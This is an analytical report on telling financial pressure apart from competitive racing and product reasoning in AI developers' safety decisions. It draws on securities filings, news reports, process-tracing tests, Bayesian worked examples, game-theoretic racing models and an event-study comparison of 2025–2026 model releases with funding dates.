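# Inferring financial pressure on AI safety decisions from public evidence

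## What outsiders are trying to infer, and from what

Companies that develop advanced AI regularly decide how long to test a model, when to release it and how many people to employ on safety. They rarely explain these choices in full, and journalists, investors, researchers and former employees often conclude that a choice was made for financial reasons. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this streamlining before a public share sale. Spider's Web ran an article titled *OpenAI poświęca nasze bezpieczeństwo dla dolarów z giełdy. Obrzydliwe* (2026), which means roughly "OpenAI is sacrificing our safety for stock-market dollars. Disgusting." Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing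 for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the change as a closer tie between safety work and model development.

An outsider has to establish what the company did before asking why. Published accounts of what it did can be wrong. In Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the editors apologised for their first version and wrote that only the head of the team had changed. The reason for a decision is usually harder to establish, because only a few executives know it and outsiders can't read the documents that record it.

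### Safety decisions and signals

A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, release, usage rules, safety staff or safety commitments. Documents that developers publish contain evidence of many of these choices.

A system card, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities and risks and the safety tests the developer ran. People notice if the card comes out weeks after the model or leaves out a test that earlier cards covered.

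A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in it covers AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI, and meeting that threshold brings extra safety rules into force. In November 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Developers write these promises before anyone knows what keeping them will cost, so later changes to the text are worth examining.

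A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a developer's models. The developer might forbid weapons design or mass surveillance, for instance. It can usually change the policy by editing a web page, and a looser policy can bring in a new group of customers.

A signal is a publicly visible fact that someone takes as evidence of why a company made a decision. Examples include a late system card and a release in the same week as a big investment. A signal may be poor evidence. For example, a system card can also be late because the person writing it was ill.

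### The counterfactual test

This report uses "financial pressure" to mean a need for cash, revenue or investor approval strong enough that the decision would have differed without it. The last condition matters because every developer would like more money, and revenue probably comes up in some meeting about every large decision at an AI company. If the company would have done the same thing anyway, money did not cause the decision.

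This gives a test that applies to any case: with another year of cash and rivals unchanged, would the decision have been different?

Suppose a developer planned ten weeks of safety testing but stopped after four and released the model just before new investors signed. If the same company with an extra year of cash would have finished all ten weeks, financial pressure explains the short testing. If it would still have stopped at four because a rival was about to launch, the explanation is competitive racing, which means acting sooner or with less caution because a rival is about to act, whatever the state of one's own finances. If it stopped because its engineers thought the remaining tests repeated earlier ones and the model was ready, the explanation is product reasoning, which means deciding on grounds of quality, user demand, cost or engineering readiness, as any software company would.

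The rivals stay fixed because a developer with both more cash and slower rivals might well test for longer, but nobody could tell which change was responsible. The choice of a year is somewhat arbitrary, but it is long enough to remove the next round of fundraising from consideration and short enough that one can still picture the same company with the same managers.

The imagined cash also has to come without conditions. A year of funding from an investor who expects a launch in March would ease the pressure of running out of money but add pressure to launch on time. For a company that already has years of cash, the useful question is whether it would have decided differently in a year when it did not need any investor's approval.

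Nobody can run this experiment, but it helps sort evidence. A manager's memo asking to shorten testing so that a payment arrives on time bears directly on the answer, while a headline about large losses bears on it only a little. The experiment also applies when a developer delays a product or turns down a contract. If a company gave up money for safety when it was short of cash, that counts against the financial explanation of its behaviour as much as a rushed release counts for it.

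### The forms that financial pressure takes

The simplest case of financial pressure is a short runway, meaning that a company's cash won't last long at its current rate of spending. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, took in $27.2 million in the first half of 2025 and lost $271.1 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It then set out to raise $560 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong, which would cover about a year of losses at that rate. This is only a rough guide to its runway, because losses and cash spending are not quite the same. A company in that position can't easily afford a six-month delay, whatever its managers think about safety.

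Runway can also shrink when expected spending rises, even if the bank balance stays the same. OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% above forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If a company burns cash 80% faster than planned, money meant to last eighteen months lasts ten.

Fixed computing commitments work more slowly. AI developers rent or buy computing capacity years ahead, and they often owe the money whether or not they use it. Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public, is unusually informative about these commitments. The November 10, 2026 amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9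 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Rijo put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so the obligations due in those twelve months roughly equal a full year's revenue.

Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitments. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments. However, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay even if demand disappoints. If that is right, the commitments would put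 financial pressure on the company only in a bad year. OpenAI also has large commitments, totaling $750 billion through 2030 according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

Investors can also attach conditions to a funding round, in which a company sells new shares at an agreed valuation. OpenAI's round of early 2026 brought in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but $35 billion of it was contingent, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The contingent part came from Amazon. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would pay $15 billion up front and could pay the other $35 billion at any time. Either of two events would oblige it to pay the rest, a filing by OpenAI to go public or a milestone that the companies redacted in the public version. The obligation would lapse if neither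 happened by the end of 2028.

Terms like these could influence a safety decision. If extra testing delays the milestone, it also delays a payment of up to $35 billion.

Amazon's later payment shows that an outsider can conclude little from the terms alone. By July 31, 2026, Amazon had paid the full amount and had not explained why, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The listing clause probably did not force the payment, since Amazon's deadline under it came no earlier than five business days after a public S-1, and OpenAI had filed only confidentially. Amazon therefore probably paid either because the secret milestone was met or because it chose to, and the public record doesn't show which.

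Revenue targets create pressure even where no contract mentions them. OpenAI closed November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal source who said this was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, which implies it had hoped for a little over $60 billion. Losing paying customers to a usage rule matters more to a company that far behind than it did when sales were ahead of plan. Targets like this are normally private, and outsiders tend to hear of them only when someone leaks that the company has missed one.

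Preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, also gives a company reasons to look orderly, growing and free of scandal. The preparation usually begins privately. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which gave it "the option to go public" after the agency's review. It filed the S-1 publicly in October and later amended it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes OpenAI replacing much of its top leadership ahead of its own expected offering, a change that the reporters attributed mainly to strategy.

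An approaching IPO does not always lead to haste. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment, and that "we don't feel pressure on that." His statement is consistent with a company putting safety ahead of money, but also with one avoiding a share sale while the public is frightened of its product, which would make good financial sense.

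The last form of financial pressure is personal, because employees of AI developers often hold much of their wealth in company shares. These are hard to sell while the company is private, and an IPO makes selling easier. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that existing holders will sell shares alongside the company and keep the proceeds. A researcher who argues that a model needs three more months of testing may therefore also be arguing for a later or smaller payday for themselves and their colleagues. It is hard for outsiders to know how often this changes anyone's mind, since people seldom announce it and may not notice it in themselves. Anthropic's structure suggests that the company takes the problem seriously, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested," has the authority to elect a majority of the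 board.

### Investor pressure on a company with plenty of cash

A long runway removes only one of these pressures. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. That would cover the $70.7 billion due in the following twelve months nearly twice over, even without revenue or IPO proceeds. It is therefore very hard to argue that a short runway forced Anthropic to rush anything in late 2026.

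But $451.6 billion of its obligations fall before the end of 2030, far more than its cash on hand. The company has to keep growing or keep raising money, and either way investors' opinion of it matters. Some investors are already asking about safety as a cost. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how the company makes money from its most capable models. Mowshowitz thinks the pressure is visible in the S-1, and argues that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

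Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote for faster releases. A single share held by the company's founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and as a public benefit corporation the company must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. Pressure from investors would therefore have to work indirectly, through the share price, the terms of the next fundraising and the value of employees' equity. Investor pressure may also favour caution, because safety is central to Anthropic's brand, as the same Morningstar analyst observed, and a serious accident would hurt sales. The counterfactual test must also allow for developers spending heavily on safeguards for commercial reasons.

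### The kinds of evidence

Most of the public evidence comes from people who were trying to sell a product, obey a law or win an argument, and very little from people who set out to explain a safety decision. It helps to know which purpose a piece of evidence served.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | The developer | To launch a product |
| System cards and safety frameworks | The developer | To describe risks and show that it keeps its commitments |
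| Usage policies | The developer | To set terms for customers and limit its liability |
| Leaks and anonymous accounts | Staff, investors or rivals, through journalists | To warn the public, or to influence a dispute |
| Statements by departing staff | Former employees | To explain a resignation or press for change |
| News of reorganisations | Managers and journalists | To direct staff, reassure outsiders or report a change |
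| Court records | The parties to a lawsuit and their witnesses | To win the case, or because a court orders it |
| Securities filings | The developer and its investors | Because the law requires it |
| Comparisons between developers | Researchers and journalists | To hold companies to a common standard |
| Studies of other industries | Academics | To measure how money affects safety where better data exist |

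Securities filings can cover a developer that has never filed anything itself. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), for instance, traces Anthropic's funding through the reports of the companies that supplied it. Amazon's quarterly report listed $8.0 billion of notes it bought from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, along with a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires thirty months after Anthropic goes public. Amazon wrote this report for its own shareholders. It is good evidence of how much money changed hands and on what terms, but it contains nothing about what Anthropic's managers were thinking.

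## Telling financial pressure from racing and product reasoning

Amazon's report records what the company paid, but an outsider who wants to know why managers made a safety decision usually has to infer the reason from the decision itself. This is hard because financial pressure, competitive racing and product reasoning often lead to the same decision. Any of the three could explain why the imaginary developer described earlier stopped its safety tests after four weeks instead of ten.

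The motives also reinforce each other. A developer that falls behind loses customers and revenue, and it has more trouble raising money because investors pay more for shares in the leader. Writers on AI risk often treat these motives as one force. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, attributes shortened safety work to both rivals' announcements and quarterly pressure from investors in the same passage. Combining them is reasonable in a general account of why safety work suffers, but it doesn't help explain a particular release.

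### How money and rivalry combine

In the simplest case, financial pressure affects the decision directly. A company with four months of cash left ships its model because it needs sales, and it would have done so even without rivals.

Financial pressure can also make a company race. For example, investors may be willing to fund the company only while it leads, so a rival's coming launch forces it to hurry. If the company would have let the rival launch first had it had another year of cash, this is financial pressure under the counterfactual test, even if everyone at the company was talking about the rival.

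Racing can create financial pressure. A developer might commit to paying for years of computing capacity to keep pace with its rivals, then rush out a product to cover the bill. Another year of cash would have changed the decision to rush, but the developer would still owe the money if its rivals disappeared.

An investment and a release can also coincide because they share a cause. A very good model may attract investors and be ready to release in the same month, even if the investment didn't speed up the release.

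One test is to imagine two changes separately: the company has another year of cash but the same rivals, or the same finances but no rivals. If only the extra cash would change the decision, financial pressure acted directly, or earlier racing had left the company in debt. If only the absence of rivals would change it, the company was racing. If either change would be enough, the two pressures worked together, as when investors will fund the company only if it leads. If neither would, product reasoning is the natural explanation, unless the cash shortage and the fear of a rival were each enough to rush the release. Ruling that out requires imagining both changes at once.

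A claim that money influenced a safety decision should therefore specify how. The Spider's Web headline about sacrificing safety for "stock-market dollars" suggests a direct effect, so proof that a rival's launch drove the change would count against it. But that proof would be consistent with a claim that OpenAI had to keep up with the rival to please investors.

### Four tests from case-study research

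Political scientists have a similar problem when they explain a war or a tax reform. One of their methods is process tracing, which explains a single event by examining evidence from inside it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such evidence, building on work by Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. They can be applied, for example, to the claim that a developer cut its safety testing short because of financial pressure.

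A straw in the wind is evidence that makes the claim slightly more or less believable. A model release in the same month that the company closed a funding round would be an example, because AI companies often release models and raise money.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to survive. If financial pressure explains the decision, the company must have needed cash, revenue or investor approval when it decided. The claim fails if the company's accounts show enough cash for three years, no large bills coming and no investor to satisfy. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the claim, because most AI developers need money most of the time.

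A smoking gun is enough to confirm the claim, but its absence does not refute it. An example would be an email from the finance chief asking the safety team to stop on Friday so that an investor's payment arrives, followed by an order to stop on Friday. Not finding such an email weakens the claim only a little, because companies rarely publish their correspondence and managers may have settled the matter by phone.

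A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose managers cut the testing to meet a payment deadline, the investor then unexpectedly dropped the deadline, and managers restored the tests the next day while a rival was still about to launch. That would be hard to explain by racing or product reasoning. Such evidence is rare, and Collier notes that investigators usually have to combine several weaker tests to get the same result, ruling out explanations one by one.

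The strength of a clue depends on what the investigator already knows. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead man has a surgical knife. The knife proves that he meant harm if such knives are extraordinarily unusual, but only suggests it if they are somewhat unusual. The same applies to a model released the day before a payment deadline. If the developer releases something most weeks, the timing is probably a coincidence, but if it releases something once a year, the timing deserves more attention.

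Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that the named tests are unnecessary because evidence varies by degree rather than falling into four types. They cite a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Evidence four times as likely under the hypothesis is useful but far from conclusive. They would rather estimate such ratios directly.

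### Bayes' rule with three motives

The ratio is called a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a signal is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule says how far the signal should move an observer's opinion. For financial pressure (F) against racing (R), given evidence E, its odds form is:

P(F | E) / P(R | E) = [P(F) / P(R)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | R)]

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To estimate P(E | F), the observer assumes that financial pressure was the motive and judges how likely the evidence would then be.

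Suppose a developer moves a release ahead of a rival's and postpones its plans to sell advertising. This example is invented, but in outline it resembles OpenAI's "code red" memo of December 2025. A company in a race would quite likely do both. A company that needed cash would be less likely to postpone a new source of revenue, and a company thinking only about its product would have little reason to care about the rival's date. If a document later showed that an investor's payment depended on the release date, that evidence would be much more likely if money was the motive, though investors sometimes attach such terms to launches that would have happened anyway.

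| | Financial pressure | Racing | Product reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of the new date and postponed advertising | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability after this signal | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the payment document | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both signals | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At each step the observer multiplies the probability in each column by the likelihood below it, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to one. After the document, the products are 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. They total 0.20, so the updated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

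Financial pressure is the leading explanation, but not by much. The new date favoured racing by three to one and the document favoured finance by six to one, so together they favour finance by two to one. A reader who initially thought racing three times as likely as finance would still lean towards racing, at three to two. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or a thousand to one, as decisive, whereas two to one is about 3 decibels.

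The calculation also assumed that, given the motive, the new date did not affect how likely the document was. This could easily be wrong, because a company racing a rival might tell its investors about the earlier date, and they might then write it into the terms of a payment. If this raises the likelihood of the document under racing from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of racing becomes 0.63 and that of finance 0.32, which reverses the conclusion.

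A more common mistake is counting repeated reports as separate evidence. Suppose a second newspaper describes the same document. An observer who treats this as new evidence of equal strength would raise the probability of financial pressure from 0.6 to 0.9. If the second reporter merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 0.6. As Fairfield and Charman explain, observers have to judge each new piece of evidence in light of what they have already counted.

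They also advise treating testimony as showing that somebody made a statement, not that the statement is true. Sam Altman's remark about OpenAI's delayed share sale, for example, shows only that a chief executive denied feeling pressure. Most chief executives would deny it whether or not they felt it, so the denial's likelihood ratio is close to one.

Another weakness of the example is that it allows only one motive to be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, observes that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply that careful wording solves the problem. For rebellions, they replace "greed matters" and "grievance matters" with separate accounts of how the two might combine, such as greedy leaders exploiting aggrieved followers. These accounts exclude one another even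 though several involve the same causes.

We can do the same here by splitting financial pressure into two explanations: the company needed money and would have hurried anyway, or it needed money and could get it only by beating the rival. Each gets half of the original one-third probability. The combined explanation predicts both signals well, so we set its likelihood at 0.6 for each. Its probability is then 0.56, compared with 0.19 for money alone, 0.19 for racing alone and 0.06 for product reasoning. The probability that money made a difference rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but the most likely explanation now involves both money and a rival. This result deserves a little suspicion, because it is easy to invent a combined motive that fits whatever has already happened. Bennett and colleagues recommend starting with simple explanations and adding complicated ones only if the evidence calls for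 them.

### Patterns that separate the motives

The most useful evidence comes from situations in which the motives point in different directions.

| Pattern | What it favours | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An act brings in cash but no advantage over rivals, such as dropping a usage rule to win a contract that no rival wants | Financial pressure | Companies with plenty of money also like revenue |
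| An act gains an advantage but costs cash, such as giving away a model that is expensive to run | Racing | Investors may reward growth in users more than income |
| Behaviour changes when the company's finances change and its rivals do nothing new | Financial pressure | Managers may know of a rival's plans before the public does |
| Behaviour changes when a rival moves and the company's finances stay the same | Racing | The rival's move may have alarmed investors |
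| Release dates follow a quality target that the company set in advance, whatever rivals and investors do | Product reasoning | Managers may have chosen the target to fit a date |
| The company gives up revenue for safety, especially when it is short of cash | Evidence against financial pressure | Caution may protect the brand or prevent lawsuits |

Spending money to gain users, for example by giving away an expensive model, is good evidence that a company isn't about to run out of cash. It is poor evidence against another form of financial pressure, the need to impress investors. A company with two years of cash might give a model away to get a higher valuation, because investors often pay for growth.

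Restraint needs a similar check. If a company holds back a model while a rival launches, it gives up sales and competitive position, which is evidence against both racing and financial pressure. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the company gives up. It gives up almost nothing by delaying a product that few people would have bought, so such a delay is weak evidence.

The details of a decision can also help identify its cause. Wang (2026) argues that different causes may produce the same general type of outcome, but that the outcomes usually differ in their details. Suppose two developers each skip half of their planned safety tests. One skips the slow tests, including cheap ones that would have run for several weeks, which suggests it was short of time. The other skips the expensive tests, including an expert review that would have taken two days, which suggests it was short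 of money. But a payment deadline can also make a company short of time, so skipping slow tests wouldn't rule out financial pressure.

### What formal models predict

Economists and others have built mathematical models in which developers trade safety for speed. An observer can use such a model to work out what they should expect to see if a company had a particular motive, but not to determine a real company's motives.

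*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up: each team has a capability c, chooses an amount of safety s and receives a score of c − s. Teams with higher scores have the advantage, so each can improve its chances by cutting safety. A disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. Money enters only as one of the resources that make a team capable, and teams cut safety even though none can run out of money. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about each other also raises the danger. One would therefore expect well-informed rivals in a crowded field to cut safety even if all of them were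 rich.

A race can also push companies to take risks that an outsider could mistake for signs of financial desperation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how competitors could keep reducing safety investment until winning is barely worthwhile for the winner, even with all the advantages of being first.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, breaks the incentive to hurry into parts. In Gan's model a lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough risk of catastrophe, and the reduction it requires is:

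Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. r is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning a commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs and Gan's illustrative numbers, the requirement is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. A common rule for all three labs would lower the requirement to 0.25%, and the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists would last 69 months instead of 18.

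The model leaves out revenue earned along the way, so its labs are never short of cash. Still, r can stand in for financial pressure, because a company desperate for money cares a great deal about getting it sooner. If setting κ to zero removes the contest, three labs would need an r of about 2.75% a month, or 33% a year instead of Gan's 3%, to reach the same 8.3%. They would then choose exactly the same speed as labs in the contest, so someone who could observe only the speed couldn't tell impatient labs from competitive ones.

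We cannot tell from Gan's numbers which kind the real labs are. Gan assumed how fast the labs race and chose κ to match that speed, so the contest necessarily accounts for whatever part of it discounting and the shared danger don't explain.

Models in which companies watch and respond to each other make more distinctive predictions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. A racing company should therefore slow down once it has good evidence that its rivals have. A company hurrying because it needs cash would have less reason to slow down, and might see its rivals' pause as a chance to win their customers. If rivals can't monitor each other well, the model becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to stop first.

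Firms can change pace without a financial cause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Under intermediate conditions, both racing and holding back can be stable, so one industry could race while another with identical finances holds back. They also find that holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities until release.

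In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous move. A real developer that trails is often losing revenue too, so either racing or financial pressure could explain its behaviour. A trailing developer with a rich parent company would be a better test, but there are few such companies to compare.

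Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it might cause. If an accident could do $50 billion of damage and the company has $5 billion, it stands to lose only a tenth of the cost, so it has too little reason to be careful, particularly about very large harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little evidence that major AI developers are judgment-proof in the usual sense. But the damage from some conceivable AI disasters would exceed any company's assets, and another year of cash wouldn't change that. Carelessness about such disasters is therefore not, by itself, a sign of financial pressure.

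Financial distress can make a firm more careful. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a failing firm loses its future profits as well as its current assets. If the most likely cause of failure is weak profits, the firm spends less on precautions than you would expect from its limited assets alone. If the most likely cause is a ruinous accident, it may spend more than is efficient. An observer who knows that a company is in trouble therefore can't predict whether its safety spending will fall without also knowing whether its managers are more afraid of weak profits or of an accident.

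### Whether the motive matters

For some purposes, the reason for an unsafe release doesn't matter. A regulator deciding whether to block a dangerous model doesn't need to know why the developer wants to release it, and a rule that every developer must finish certain tests applies regardless of the developer's finances.

The motive matters more for preventing the next unsafe release, because a remedy for one motive may not address another. If a company cut testing because it was running out of money, funding without a launch deadline could help. Trout favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes, which would make a company pay for risk in advance through premiums. Evans and Gilpatric prefer requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but Trout objects that this could push more of them towards bankruptcy.

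Extra cash would not slow a racing company, which might spend it on more computing power. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Requiring more safety work helps only partly, because the labs respond by racing faster. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on speed lowers it to 6%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development.

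If the engineers believed that the remaining tests were redundant, neither more money nor an agreement with rivals to slow down would have changed their minds. They would have needed evidence that those tests catch problems the earlier ones missed.

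## Release dates set against funding rounds, rival launches and investor events

Developers announce new models publicly and usually announce funding rounds too, so anyone can compare the dates. If a company launches a model a week before new investors sign, the timing could mean that it hurried for their sake. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on how much money was tied to the launch date and how often the two events would fall close together anyway.

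### What a few weeks are worth

Anthropic states in its S-1 that model versions released in the previous six months produced over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which comes to more than $13 billion. A delay would have cost the company much less than that, because many customers would have kept paying for older versions. A company that moves its customers to a new version every few months would also report a high percentage, even if its sales never grew.

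Revenue growth gives a better estimate. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, and third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion. If the same growth had come a month later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.8 billion lower, which is a third of the difference between the two quarters.

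Anthropic could afford to lose that. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the filing a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but most of that loss must have come from accounting charges, because the company still held nearly all the money it had raised.

A release date can matter more through its effect on the share price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $30 billion in April 2026 and over $47 billion by the time of its funding round on May 28. That round valued the company at $965 billion, about 20 times annualised revenue. At the same multiple, April's revenue would have supported a valuation of about $600 billion. Investors also pay for expected growth, so the real difference would probably have been smaller, but a company about to sell shares still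 has a reason to release its best model before the sale.

*OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (龙) cites an August 15 Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion. Unnamed sources attributed most of the increase to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. That share seems high. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue grew 20% from June to July, according to Estrada. A 20% rise that ends near $40 billion is a little under $7 billion of the $16 billion increase, so GPT-5.6 probably accounts for roughly half of the year's growth, and some of that might have come without it.

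### How to run an event study

Economists measure how news affects a share price with event studies, which compare the price movement in a short window around an announcement with the share's normal movement. An outsider can do something similar with release dates by counting how many fall near a funding event and comparing that count with the number expected by chance.

The investigator has to list the releases before looking at the funding dates, using a rule such as "every new numbered model that paying customers can use." Without a rule, the investigator could easily include a minor update just because it came out the same week as a funding round.

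The list of financial events also needs a rule for choosing dates, because a funding round has several. Investors may agree to terms weeks before the company announces the round, and send the money after the announcement. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced on May 28, 2026 consisted of earlier commitments from large cloud companies. A model released that week could hardly have been rushed to win that $15 billion.

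The investigator also has to choose a window, the maximum number of days between a release and an event for the two to count as close. A wider window catches more real cases of hurrying but also more coincidences. For claims that a company rushed to close a round, it makes sense to count only releases that came before the money, because a company can't have rushed a model to secure money that had already arrived without conditions. An investigator who tries windows of three, seven, fourteen and thirty days and reports the most striking result has run four tests, and should say so.

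The last step is to test whether releases coincide with these events more often than they would by chance. One simple method is to shift the whole list of release dates by a random number of days, count the coincidences, and repeat this thousands of times. If the real count is no higher than most of the shifted counts, the dates show no sign of a link.

### How often dates coincide by chance

Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year and has two funding events, and the investigator counts any release within 14 days either side. Each window covers 29 days, so together they cover 58 days, or about 16% of the year. If the release dates have nothing to do with funding, the probability of at least one coincidence is:

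1 − (1 − 58/365)^12 ≈ 0.87

A single coincidence is almost worthless as evidence, because the chance of at least one is 87%. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.9 a year. Five or more would be notable, since that would happen by chance in only about 3% of years. Counting only releases on the day of a funding event or in the 14 days before it lowers the chance of at least one coincidence to 64%.

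Rival launches are more frequent, so coincidences with them mean even less. With 20 rival launches a year and windows of seven days either side, each launch covers 15 days, and the share of all days that fall near at least one launch is:

1 − (1 − 15/365)^20 ≈ 0.57

A release on more than half of all possible dates would therefore look like a response to a rival. A developer with 12 releases of its own would also have about a 48% chance of launching on the same day as a rival at least once during the year by coincidence.

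These figures assume that dates are scattered evenly and independently, which isn't quite true. Companies avoid weekends and late December, and several like to launch around big conferences, so coincidences with rivals should be more common than the formula predicts. Financial events can cluster too. Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 on June 1, 2026, four days after announcing its round, so the two windows overlap and together cover only 33 days. Sliding the calendar accounts for most of this, because it keeps the spacing between releases and between financial events.

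### The record for 2025 and 2026

The table lists some of the main releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI beside the companies' funding rounds and filings. It omits other releases, especially from 2026.

| Period | Model releases | Funding and investor events |
|---|---|---|
| Feb–Mar 2025 | xAI: Grok 3 (Feb 17); Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24); OpenAI: GPT-4.5 (Feb 27); Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25) | Anthropic raises $3.5bn (Mar 3); OpenAI raises $40bn (Mar 31) |
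| Apr–May 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-4.1 (Apr 14) and o3 (Apr 16); Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 22) | |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | xAI: Grok 4 (Jul 9); Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug 5); OpenAI: GPT-5 (Aug 7) | xAI raises $10bn in debt and equity (about Jul 1) |
| Sep–Oct 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29) and Haiku 4.5 (Oct 15) | Anthropic raises $13bn (Sep 2) |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.1 (Nov 12); xAI: Grok 4.1 (Nov 17); Google: Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18); Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 24); OpenAI: GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Microsoft and Nvidia pledge up to $15bn to Anthropic (Nov 18) |
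| Jan–Mar 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 5); OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5); Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) | xAI raises $20bn (Jan 6); Anthropic raises $30bn (Feb 12); OpenAI completes $122bn round (Mar 31) |
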